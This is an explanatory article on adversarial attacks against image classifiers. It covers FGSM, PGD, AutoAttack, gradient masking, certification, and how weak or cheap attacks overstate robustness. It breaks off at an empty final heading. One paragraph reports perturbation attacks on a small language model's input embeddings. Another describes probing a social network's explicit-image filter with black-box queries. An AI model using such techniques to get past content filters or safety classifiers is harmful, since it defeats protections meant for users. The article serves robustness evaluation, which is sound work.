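# Cheaper adversarial attacks and the evaluation of defences

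## Adversarial attacks and how their cost is counted

An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for a small change to an input that makes a trained model give a wrong output. Most research concerns image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Researchers measure robustness by running an attack on every image in a test set and reporting the share of images on which it fails. That share depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. A thorough attack may run the model thousands of times for one image, so many papers propose attacks that need less computation. Such an attack is useful if it still finds the errors that a thorough one finds, but if it misses them, the model looks more robust than it is.

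### Classifiers, perturbations and norms

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the logits fit the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the logits into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. This loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, while an attacker changes the image to increase it.

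An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the model gets wrong although the perturbation δ stays within a stated limit, ε (epsilon). The limit means nothing until one says how to measure δ, and four measures are common:

- l0 counts the entries that change at all.
- l1 adds up the absolute sizes of the changes.
- l2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ.
- l-infinity is the largest change to any single entry.

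The most common setting for small colour images is an l-infinity limit of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by the full allowance produces a perturbation with l0 size 3,072, l1 size about 96, l2 size about 1.74 and l-infinity size about 0.031. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in all four norms, which is about 32 times the l-infinity limit but smaller in l2 than the perturbation spread across the whole image.

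Papers also differ in scale. Some write ε = 8 where others write 8/255, and the software library *Foolbox* (2017) divides every distance by the allowed range of values to remove the ambiguity. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly. A limit that is too generous makes the test pointless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey.

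### Robust accuracy

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, define robust accuracy at a limit ε as the model's accuracy when an adversary may change every test input within that limit. Measuring it exactly would require the best possible adversary, but finding the smallest harmful perturbation is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, and existing exact methods do not scale to commonly used networks. Papers therefore report accuracy under a particular attack, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. When an attack fails on an image, there may be no adversarial example within the limit, or the attack may have missed one, for instance because of gradient masking (the model's gradients are useless to the attacker although adversarial examples remain).

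Attacks solve one of two problems. A fixed-limit attack takes ε as given and looks for any error inside it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model misclassifying x + δ.

In both cases x + δ must remain a valid image. The choice of attack affects computing time. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, and those distances give the whole robustness curve (robust accuracy plotted against ε). A fixed-limit attack gives one point on that curve per run. Croce and Hein timed both kinds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 restarts each. Their minimum-norm attack, FAB, took 12,093 seconds for all limits, while a standard fixed-limit attack took 31,900 seconds for five limits. They acknowledge that the fixed-limit attack would take less time if the tester skipped images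 that had already failed at a smaller limit.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes with each input value. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, sometimes just the predicted label. Someone testing their own model has white-box access, which most of the attacks below assume.

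### One gradient step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is easiest to derive for a model whose score is linear, s(x) = w·x + b. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the terms wᵢδᵢ. Under an l-infinity limit the attacker chooses each δᵢ separately from the range −ε to ε, and each term is largest when δᵢ has full size and the same sign as wᵢ. So the best perturbation is

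δ = ε · sign(w),

and it raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and an average absolute weight m, the gain is εmn. It grows with the number of inputs although no single input moves by more than ε. Take n = 3,072, m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255: the score rises by about 0.96. A random pattern of plus and minus 8/255 would typically shift it by about 0.017, if the weights are all of similar size, because the terms mostly cancel.

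A deep network is not linear, but close to x its loss behaves roughly like L(x, y) + δ·∇ₓL(x, y), where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient takes the place of w, and FGSM follows:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This needs one forward pass, in which the network computes the loss, and one backward pass, which carries derivatives back from the loss to the input.

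The formula is exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks the formula is an approximation, and later evidence suggests a rough one. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they are exactly linear within each of many small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an input and its FGSM example do not fall in the same region, and that the FGSM direction shows more non-linearity than a random one. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear account of why adversarial examples exist. For an attacker, it means the gradient at x can become inaccurate well before the step ends.

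### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. Mądry and colleagues made it the reference attack, with the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π returns the point to the allowed region. For an l-infinity limit, the projection just clips each value to within ε of the original, then to between 0 and 1. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit. A tester can also run it several times from different random points (restarts) and count the attack on that image as successful if any run succeeds.

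Mądry and colleagues report how well two of their networks, both trained to resist PGD, withstand the attack as it gets longer. Each pass count in the table is twice the number of steps, multiplied by the number of starts.

| Network and limit | Attack | Passes per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FGSM | 2 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 14 | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 40 | 45.8% |
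| MNIST digits, 0.3 | FGSM | 2 | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 80 | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 200 | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 1,600 | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 4,000 | 89.3% |

The CIFAR-10 network classifies 87.3% of unchanged images correctly. Its accuracy is ten points lower under an attack with twenty gradient steps than under FGSM, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness. Additional passes have quickly diminishing returns on MNIST, where going from 200 to 4,000 lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, though accuracy was still falling in the last row of the table.

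### Units of cost

The unit of computation below is the pass, meaning one forward or one backward run through the model. Several papers call this a query, which can be confusing because in work on black-box attacks a query is one input submitted to the model. PGD with 20 steps takes 40 passes per image, not counting the final forward pass that checks the result. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so one evaluation takes 400,000 passes, compared with 10,000 for measuring ordinary accuracy. Ten restarts raise the total to 4 million, and testing at five perturbation limits raises it to 20 million. These figures are upper bounds, because a tester can drop an image once the attack has fooled the model on it. Testing therefore takes more passes for models that resist the attack better.

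Many papers compare attacks by iterations instead, but the number of passes per iteration varies between attacks. PGD uses two and FAB three, so Croce and Hein gave PGD 1.5 times as many iterations to equalise the total passes. Other attacks add restarts or search internally for a good setting, so they use far more passes than their iteration count suggests. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark that counts every pass an attack makes and stops it at 2,000 per image, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran two implementations of DeepFool, an older minimum-norm attack, on CIFAR-10 under the l2 norm. Both used about 260 forward passes per image, but the first used 255 backward passes and the second 1,341. The second took 318 seconds, compared with 21 for the first, and fooled the models less often.

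Passes are a better unit than iterations, but counting them treats forward and backward passes as equal, and backward passes themselves vary in running time. Croce and Hein matched PGD and FAB in passes, yet their CIFAR-10 timings work out at roughly 6,400 seconds per perturbation limit for PGD and 12,100 for one FAB run. Part of the gap is probably because FAB's standard form needs gradients for all ten classes at every iteration, while PGD needs only the gradient of the loss.

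Wall-clock time reflects such differences, but it also depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. Cinà and colleagues timed Foolbox's implementation of the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, at 692 seconds and another library's implementation of PGD (AdvLib) at 282 seconds, although each made about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes per image. When the two attacks processed one image at a time, they took almost the same time (10.2 and 10.0 seconds), so the difference came from how the code processed batches.

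Another measure is successful attacks per second. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) attacked language models by perturbing the numerical vectors that represent the input text. Against Qwen3-4B, a small language model, FGSM succeeded on 12.6% of prompts and PGD with ten steps on 35.6%. But FGSM processed ten times as many prompts per second, so it produced 0.65 successes per second against PGD's 0.18. This measure may be sensible for someone who needs a large supply of adversarial examples, but it is the wrong one for a robustness test, because fooling a model quickly on easy inputs doesn't show whether it can be fooled on hard ones.

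A black-box attacker cannot run backward passes through the model and needs many more forward passes, or queries. According to Ciosek and colleagues, attacks that estimate a gradient from the model's outputs typically need hundreds to thousands of queries per input. The original Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, needed more than 100,000 on large images, and its successors need ten to a thousand times fewer. Some queries also do the attacker more harm than others. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) consider an attacker who probes a social network's filter for explicit images. The filter flags about half the queries made by existing attacks, so if the network closes an account after ten violations, the attacker loses it after about twenty posts.

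### Testing and training

The compute an attack needs matters in two places, the first of which is testing finished models. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) estimates that PGD with 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much compute as ordinary inference. AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test for image classifiers, takes even more. Any adversarial examples the attack misses during this testing inflate the published robust accuracy.

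The second is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested problems. The inner problem is the attack, which maximises the loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the model's weights to minimise the loss on the examples the attack finds. The attack runs again each time an image is used in training. An ordinary training step takes two passes per image, and seven PGD steps add fourteen, so the computation rises eightfold. For 100 rounds through 50,000 training images, that means 80 million passes instead of 10 million. Mądry and colleagues left out restarts during training because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

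This second use first made a one-step attack attractive. Earlier researchers had generated adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that was too slow to run inside a training loop. With FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues could produce new examples throughout training, and their digit classifier's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They measured both error rates with FGSM, which they had also used to generate the training examples.

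## What a successful or failed attack proves

FGSM still fooled the adversarially trained classifier on 17.9% of digits, which proves that adversarial examples exist for those digits. The attack's failure on the other 82.1% shows only that one step along the gradient did not produce an error.

A successful attack produces a changed image that anyone can check by measuring its distance from the original and running the model on it once. It doesn't matter how the attacker found the image. But the change must stay within the limit the defence claims to withstand. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a small l-infinity perturbation does not refute a defence that claimed resistance only to l2 perturbations. If the model adds random noise to its inputs, one wrong answer may be due to chance, so the attacker has to show that the image still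 fools the model under fresh noise.

A failed attack produces no adversarial example to check, so it does not prove whether one exists. Determining this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, according to *RobustBlack* (2024).

The upper bound on robust accuracy follows from simple counting. Take n test images. Let V be the number that some allowed perturbation turns into errors (counting images the model gets wrong from the start), and F the number on which the attack produces an error. The attack can only find errors that exist, so F ≤ V and

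measured robust accuracy = 1 − F/n ≥ 1 − V/n = true robust accuracy.

Further searching for adversarial examples can only lower the measured robust accuracy, provided the tester keeps every success. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 70. Each alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they prove that the true robust accuracy on these images is at most 30%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image across all attacks, instead of the average result of the single best attack.

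An upper bound on robust accuracy can be far above the true value even after a long search. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a new attack with a very compute-intensive version of PGD on an MNIST model. The two attacks gave valid upper bounds on l2 robust accuracy, but these differed by more than 22 percentage points, so the higher one was nearly useless as an estimate of the model's robustness.

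Evaluators can check whether an attack's failure is informative by running the same attack where it should succeed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying the defence so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then attacking the modified version. If the attack finds none there, its failure on the original is not evidence of robustness. If it finds some, it has passed a minimum test but may still miss harder examples on the original.

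### Bounds from below

Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. A certification method tries to prove that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the model's prediction for a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof covers perturbations up to size ε. Images without a proof may still be robust, so robust accuracy can be higher than certified accuracy. If a model has a certified accuracy of 40% and an accuracy of 47% under attack, the attack overestimates robust accuracy by at most 7 percentage points.

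A widely used method is randomized smoothing. It certifies a new classifier built from the original network, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and returns the class that wins the most votes. Moving the image slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote shares cannot change much. If one class wins a share p of the votes, with p above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the prediction stays the same within an l2 distance of

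R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The formula uses nothing about the network except p. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, any two functions with the same p get the same worst-case bound. The bound has to hold for the most fragile of them, so a particular network may be more robust than its certificate.

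The tester also has to estimate p by sampling. If the model assigns all 200 noisy copies to the same class, and the tester accepts a 0.1% chance of error, the result establishes only that p is at least 0.966, which gives R = 0.46. With 100,000 copies all assigned to the same class, R rises to 0.95. Certification therefore takes many forward passes too, but using fewer makes the model look less robust, whereas reducing the computation spent on an attack makes it look more robust. Each certificate also has that small chance of being wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) certified 500 photographs with a 0.1% chance of error for each, and correcting the overall accuracy for this made almost no visible difference.

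Robustness measured by attack can be much higher than certified accuracy. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), it was higher in every test, by up to 30 points. The paper attributes the size of the gap to certifying with only 200 samples. But the attack was also weak, because it computed its perturbations on a different model. In addition, certified accuracy is a share of all inputs, while the attack figure is a share of only those the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 80% of inputs correctly and withstands attack on 90% of those, its robust accuracy over all inputs is 72%.

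Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but note that a proof covers specific images and that proof methods often need a network designed for them. In 2019 the best defences without proofs had far higher estimated robustness than those with proofs. For most models, then, the only robustness figure is an upper bound, and how far it lies above the true value is unknown.

### How a ranking reverses

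A loose bound would do little harm to comparisons if it were equally loose for every defence. Here is an invented case in which it isn't, with two defences and the same attack on the same 1,000 images:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| True robust accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Images with an adversarial example | 500 | 550 |
| Images on which the attack succeeds | 480 | 400 |
| Measured robust accuracy | 52% | 60% |

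Both measured figures are correct upper bounds, yet they put the defences in the wrong order. The attack overstates A's robustness by 2 points and B's by 15, so B appears to lead by 8 points when A actually leads by 5. Running the same attack on both defences does not prevent this, because the attack may suit one of them better. Using different attacks is worse. Carlini and colleagues warn against conclusions such as "A is more robust against attack X and B against attack Y", especially when one of the attacks is weak.

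*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) reports a small reversal of this kind. Scionis, Melis and colleagues attacked 30 published defences with sets of minimum-norm attacks that used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They scored each defence by the area under its robustness curve, relative to a reference curve that takes the most resistant defence for each image. Under the l0 norm on CIFAR-10, a defence labelled C15 led another, C8, by 60.3 to 59.8 at 4,000 passes, but C8 led by 62.6 to 57.0 at 8,000. C8's score rose because the reference curve fell, not because C8 withstood more. Six of the paper's eight rankings kept the same order at all three pass counts.

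### Rejecting a defence early

Scionis and colleagues also use the upper-bound argument to save computation. Suppose a tester has run 12,000 passes per image on an established defence and wants to know whether a new candidate improves on it. The tester first runs 4,000 passes per image on the candidate, with the same images and norm. More passes can only lower the candidate's robustness curve, so if the whole curve already lies below that of the established defence, the tester can reject the candidate at once. If the curves are close or cross, the tester continues the attack with more passes.

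Scionis and colleagues compare a candidate defence, C9, with an established one, C6, under the l-infinity norm. C9's curve after 4,000 passes lies entirely below C6's curve after 12,000. At the usual limit of 8/255, C9 is at 36.0% and C6 is at 66.7%. They conclude that C9 is less robust than C6 at every perturbation size and that running the remaining 8,000 passes on C9 would only widen the gap.

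The argument does not fully support that conclusion. More passes cannot raise C9's curve, but C6's 66.7% is also an upper bound, so a better attack could still lower it. AutoAttack had already brought C6 down to 66.5% on 1,000 images, so it must have found at least two adversarial examples that were not found in the 12,000 passes. The rule proves only that C9 will not beat the score on record for C6.

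A new attack would reverse this verdict only if it lowered C6's score by more than 30 points while C9's stayed the same. That seems unlikely, since two different sets of attacks gave C6 scores within 0.2 points of each other. But the rule can reject the more robust defence when the established one scores well only because an attack failed. If B from the table above is the established defence and A is the candidate, the rule rejects A for scoring 52% against B's 60%, even though A is more robust. A certified accuracy for the established defence could rule out this error. If C6 had a certified accuracy above 36.0%, C9 could never overtake it at that limit on those images.

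The verdict also applies to only one norm. C9's developers trained it against l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations, while C6's used l-infinity alone. Under the l1 norm, at the usual limit of 12, C9 scores 40.7% after 4,000 passes and C6 only 7.8% after 12,000, so the same comparison would favour C9.

### Why attacks fail: gradient masking

An attack may miss adversarial examples because it stops too early, which more steps can fix. Gradient masking, where the gradient is too small or points the wrong way, is harder to overcome. A developer can cause it unintentionally, as Goodfellow notes in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018).

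FGSM can miss an adversarial example when the loss curves sharply near the original image. Suppose the attacker may change a single input value by an amount t between −8 and 8. The margin is the correct logit minus the highest other logit, so the model errs when the margin is negative. At t = 0 the margin is 1. It falls by 0.1 per unit increase in t between t = −1 and t = 1, and rises by 0.2 per unit everywhere else. The loss gradient at t = 0 therefore points towards positive t. FGSM moves to t = 8 and fails, because the margin there is 2.3. An adversarial example exists at t = −8, where the margin is −0.3.

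More steps do not help here. With a step size of 2, starting from the original value, PGD moves to t = 2, where the slope is reversed, returns to 0, and keeps alternating between the two. Random starts help because any start below −1 leads to the adversarial example. Each random start has a 7 in 16 chance of falling there, so ten of them have a 99.7% chance of finding the example.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured this effect in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They attacked two versions of Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training with a one-step attack. They used variants of FGSM that push the image towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The table gives error rates on 10,000 images at an l-infinity limit of 16/256.

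| Attack | Gradients computed | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1 | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 1 | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 2 | 86.3% | 58.3% |

For the adversarially trained network, a random first step more than doubled the error rate without computing an additional gradient, and it worked better than a first step along the network's own gradient. Perturbations that Tramèr and colleagues computed on a different network and transferred to this one caused more errors (up to 36.3%) than the one-step attack on the network itself. The average gradient near the images was larger than in the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss was not flat there, but the gradient pointed in a poor direction for the attack.

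The other mechanism is saturation, which leaves almost no gradient. The standard example is defensive distillation, a defence that trains one network on the output probabilities of another. During training, it divides the logits by a constant, such as 30, before converting them into probabilities. It drops the division afterwards. Suppose there are two classes and the divided logits differ by 4. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit then has the same size as the wrong class's probability, 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018. Without the division, the logits differ by 120 and the probability is about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. This is smaller than the smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The gradient with respect to the image is then also zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged.

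The attacker can divide the logits by 30 again. This restores the gradient without changing the order of the classes, so an adversarial example for the rescaled model also fools the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used this rescaling, with two other minor changes, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Their attack made the model output a chosen wrong digit for 96.4% of MNIST images.

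Masking can also mislead methods that estimate a lower bound on the perturbation needed to fool a model. CLEVER does this by sampling gradients at random points around an image. Goodfellow's counterexample adds a layer that rounds each input value to one of 255 levels per unit. This barely changes what the model does with an ordinary image file, but it makes the function flat almost everywhere, so CLEVER would find only zero gradients and rate a fragile model as extremely robust. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses logits, which avoids saturated probabilities, and that sampling at many points probably avoids local curvature. It concedes that rounding layers need separate treatment. CLEVER still only estimates the lower bound, and the estimate can be above the true value.

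A tester can look for signs of gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues consider it strong evidence of masking when gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, since a white-box attacker has strictly more information than a black-box attacker. But the absence of such signs proves little. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that passes the five customary checks even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from masking.

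### Sampling error and attack error

So far the argument has concerned a fixed set of images. A published score usually stands for the model's behaviour on all images of the same kind, and the choice of test images adds an error of its own. With n randomly chosen images and a robust accuracy of p, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a measured robust accuracy of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 images, 1 point with 10,000, and almost 10 points with 100. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) used 100 images for each of its evaluations, so the 48% robust accuracy it reports for an adversarially trained model is compatible with anything from about 38% to 58%.

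An attack that misses the worst case always makes a model look more robust than it is, whereas sampling error can go in either direction. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues explain that the ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, but the loss under an attack is biased downwards from the worst case. Testing more images does not remove this bias, which can be much larger than the sampling error. For example, one defence's accuracy fell from 75% to below 10% when Uesato and colleagues attacked it with a stronger method.

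Sampling error can offset the error from a weak attack. Suppose a model's true robust accuracy is 60% and the attack overstates it by 2 points. On 1,000 random images, the measured figure will be 62%, give or take 3 points, and in about one sample out of ten it will be below 60%. The figure is still an upper bound on robust accuracy for those 1,000 images, but not on the model's robust accuracy in general.

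Comparing two defences on the same images reduces the sampling error, because only images on which one defence withstands the attack and the other fails affect the difference between them. Suppose one defence withstands the attack on 60% of images and the other on 58%, and their results differ on 10% of images. The margin of error on the difference is then about 2 points with 1,000 shared images, compared with more than 4 points if each defence is tested on a separate sample of 1,000.

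A tester with a fixed amount of computation can attack more images, which reduces sampling error, or attack each image for longer, which reduces the error from missing successful attacks. Four million passes are enough for 10,000 images at 400 passes each, or for 1,000 images at 4,000 each. Using 10,000 images instead of 1,000 cuts the sampling margin from 3 points to 1. Using fewer images is better if the longer attack lowers the measured accuracy by several points. The tester can check this by first running both attacks on the same few hundred images.

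## AutoAttack: the standard evaluation and where its cost goes

A tester who runs PGD has to choose a step size, a loss function, a number of steps and a number of restarts, and a poor choice makes the model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removes these choices by combining four attacks, with every setting fixed in advance, into one test called AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on about 50 published models without adapting it to any of them. They present it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest attack possible.

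### PGD with an automatic step size

Two of AutoAttack's four parts use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. When Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes, the loss usually stopped rising after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of such an attack's strength.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, which is the full width of the range in which each input value may move. It reviews its progress at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

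- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the attack has found no higher loss since then.

After halving the step, APGD continues from the best point it has found. Each move adds three quarters of the new step to a quarter of the previous move. At ε = 8/255, the first 22 iterations use steps of 16/255. If only 16 of them (73%) raise the loss, the step drops to 8/255.

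APGD's large first steps help in the earlier masking example with a single input value t, where PGD with a step of 2 got stuck near t = 0. APGD starts with a step of 16 and jumps to t = 8. The gradient there points back, and the next two moves take it to −2 and then to −8, where the adversarial example is.

APGD sets its checkpoints as fractions of the total number of iterations, so a short run differs from the first part of a long one. With 25 iterations, APGD may halve its step size after 6. Longer runs raise the loss more slowly at first but reach higher values in the end.

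Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness, giving every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. But the average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the best single version of PGD. APGD did worse mainly on models with masked gradients, where PGD with a constant step of 2ε did best because it works almost like a random search.

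### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Changing the loss made more difference than changing the step size. With the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, APGD's average on the same 43 models fell from 54.0% to 48.5%. The loss is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival. For a correctly classified image the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only when the model errs.

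Suppose the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the correct class. The loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all logits by 30 gives −(150 − 90)/(150 − 30), which is still −0.5 because the factor cancels. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, since the formula contains only differences. These operations don't change the model's decisions either, so very large logits alone don't protect a network against an attack that uses this loss.

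Cross-entropy lacks this property, which is how defensive distillation removed the gradient. The gradient can also vanish without distillation. On one CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero. APGD with cross-entropy reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.3% on unchanged images to 79.7%, while the targeted attack with the DLR loss reduced it to 41.2%.

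An older loss from Carlini and Wagner uses the margin without the denominator. Unlike cross-entropy, it doesn't saturate, but rescaling the logits still changes it. In the comparison, it was up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss, which tries to raise the logit z_t of one chosen wrong class above that of the correct class:

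Targeted-DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

The denominator has to change because the target may have the third-highest logit. With the original denominator, the fraction would then equal 1 for every image, so the gradient would be zero.

APGD runs this targeted attack nine times, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. An untargeted attack pushes towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, so it can get stuck near a class it never reaches even when another is within reach. On colour images, the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models, sometimes by 12 points. Part of that difference may come from extra computation, since the comparison used nine targeted runs but only five untargeted ones. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave out 990 of the 999 wrong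 classes on ImageNet.

### FAB and Square Attack

FAB is a minimum-norm attack that the same two researchers had published earlier. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current point. Let g be the gap between the correct class's logit and the target class's logit. Under the l-infinity norm, the distance to the flattened boundary is g divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g's gradient. If g is 0.5 and that sum is 20, the distance is 0.025, or about 6.4/255. FAB moves towards the boundary, keeps the new point close to the original image, and repeats. Whenever it finds a misclassified point, it moves back towards the original to look for a smaller perturbation. AutoAttack only checks whether the perturbation is smaller than ε.

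The original FAB is too slow and needs too much memory on datasets with many classes, so AutoAttack uses a version that considers one target class per run, again with nine runs of 100 iterations.

Square Attack needs no gradients. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square of the image, runs the model once, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, following a schedule made for 10,000 forward passes. AutoAttack allows 5,000, so the search ends halfway through the schedule.

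Square Attack can catch defences whose output changes in jumps, which makes their gradients unreliable for attacks to follow. One such defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer of the network. FAB found no adversarial examples against it, leaving robust accuracy at 79.3%. Targeted APGD lowered the figure to 32.3%, Square Attack to 20.4%, and the four parts together to 18.5%. That still overestimated the defence's robustness, since the figure fell to 8.0% on 500 images when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 passes and ten restarts.

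The table gives the most passes each part can take on one image, assuming three passes per iteration for FAB. The last column gives each part's worst result across the models in the main evaluation, measured as the difference in robust accuracy from the best single part on the same model.

| Part | Runs | Passes per image | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 of 100 iterations | 200 | 89 points |
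| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 of 100 iterations | 1,800 | 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 9 of 100 iterations | 2,700 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 1 of 5,000 iterations | 5,000 | 70 points |
| All four | | 9,700 | |

Square Attack did even worse on one network in the paper's appendix, leaving its accuracy at 88.6% when targeted APGD had reduced it to almost zero. Only targeted APGD never failed badly, but the other attacks can still find errors that it misses. On another network, targeted APGD left accuracy at 33.6% and FAB left it at 31.2%, but all four attacks together reduced it to 29.4%.

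### The standard version and RobustBench

In the introduction to their paper, Croce and Hein mention five restarts for each gradient-based attack and a variant, AutoAttack+, that needs slightly more compute. But the section that defines the test has the single cross-entropy run and the targeted runs described above, so the introduction apparently reflects an earlier design. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) describes the same four parts as the standard configuration.

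To compare the attacks, Croce and Hein reported a separate result for each on the whole test set. The standard version instead runs the attacks in the order of the table, and each receives only the images on which the earlier ones failed. The final robust accuracy should be about the same, but models that are easy to fool take much less computation to evaluate.

Models that add randomness to their computations need a different setup, which takes more computation. For these models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step and ran APGD on the two losses without targets. They left out FAB because its perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that fresh noise can undo them. Square Attack tried 1,000 changes per image and tested each with 20 forward passes. The whole setup takes 28,000 passes per image, 20,000 of them in Square Attack.

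RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models, ranks its entries by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its l2 and l-infinity rankings each use a single perturbation limit (0.5 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10). This makes scores from different papers comparable, but the order of the models can depend on the limit. Scionis and colleagues repeated the AutoAttack ranking at ten limits, and 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under the l2 norm.

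### Where the passes go

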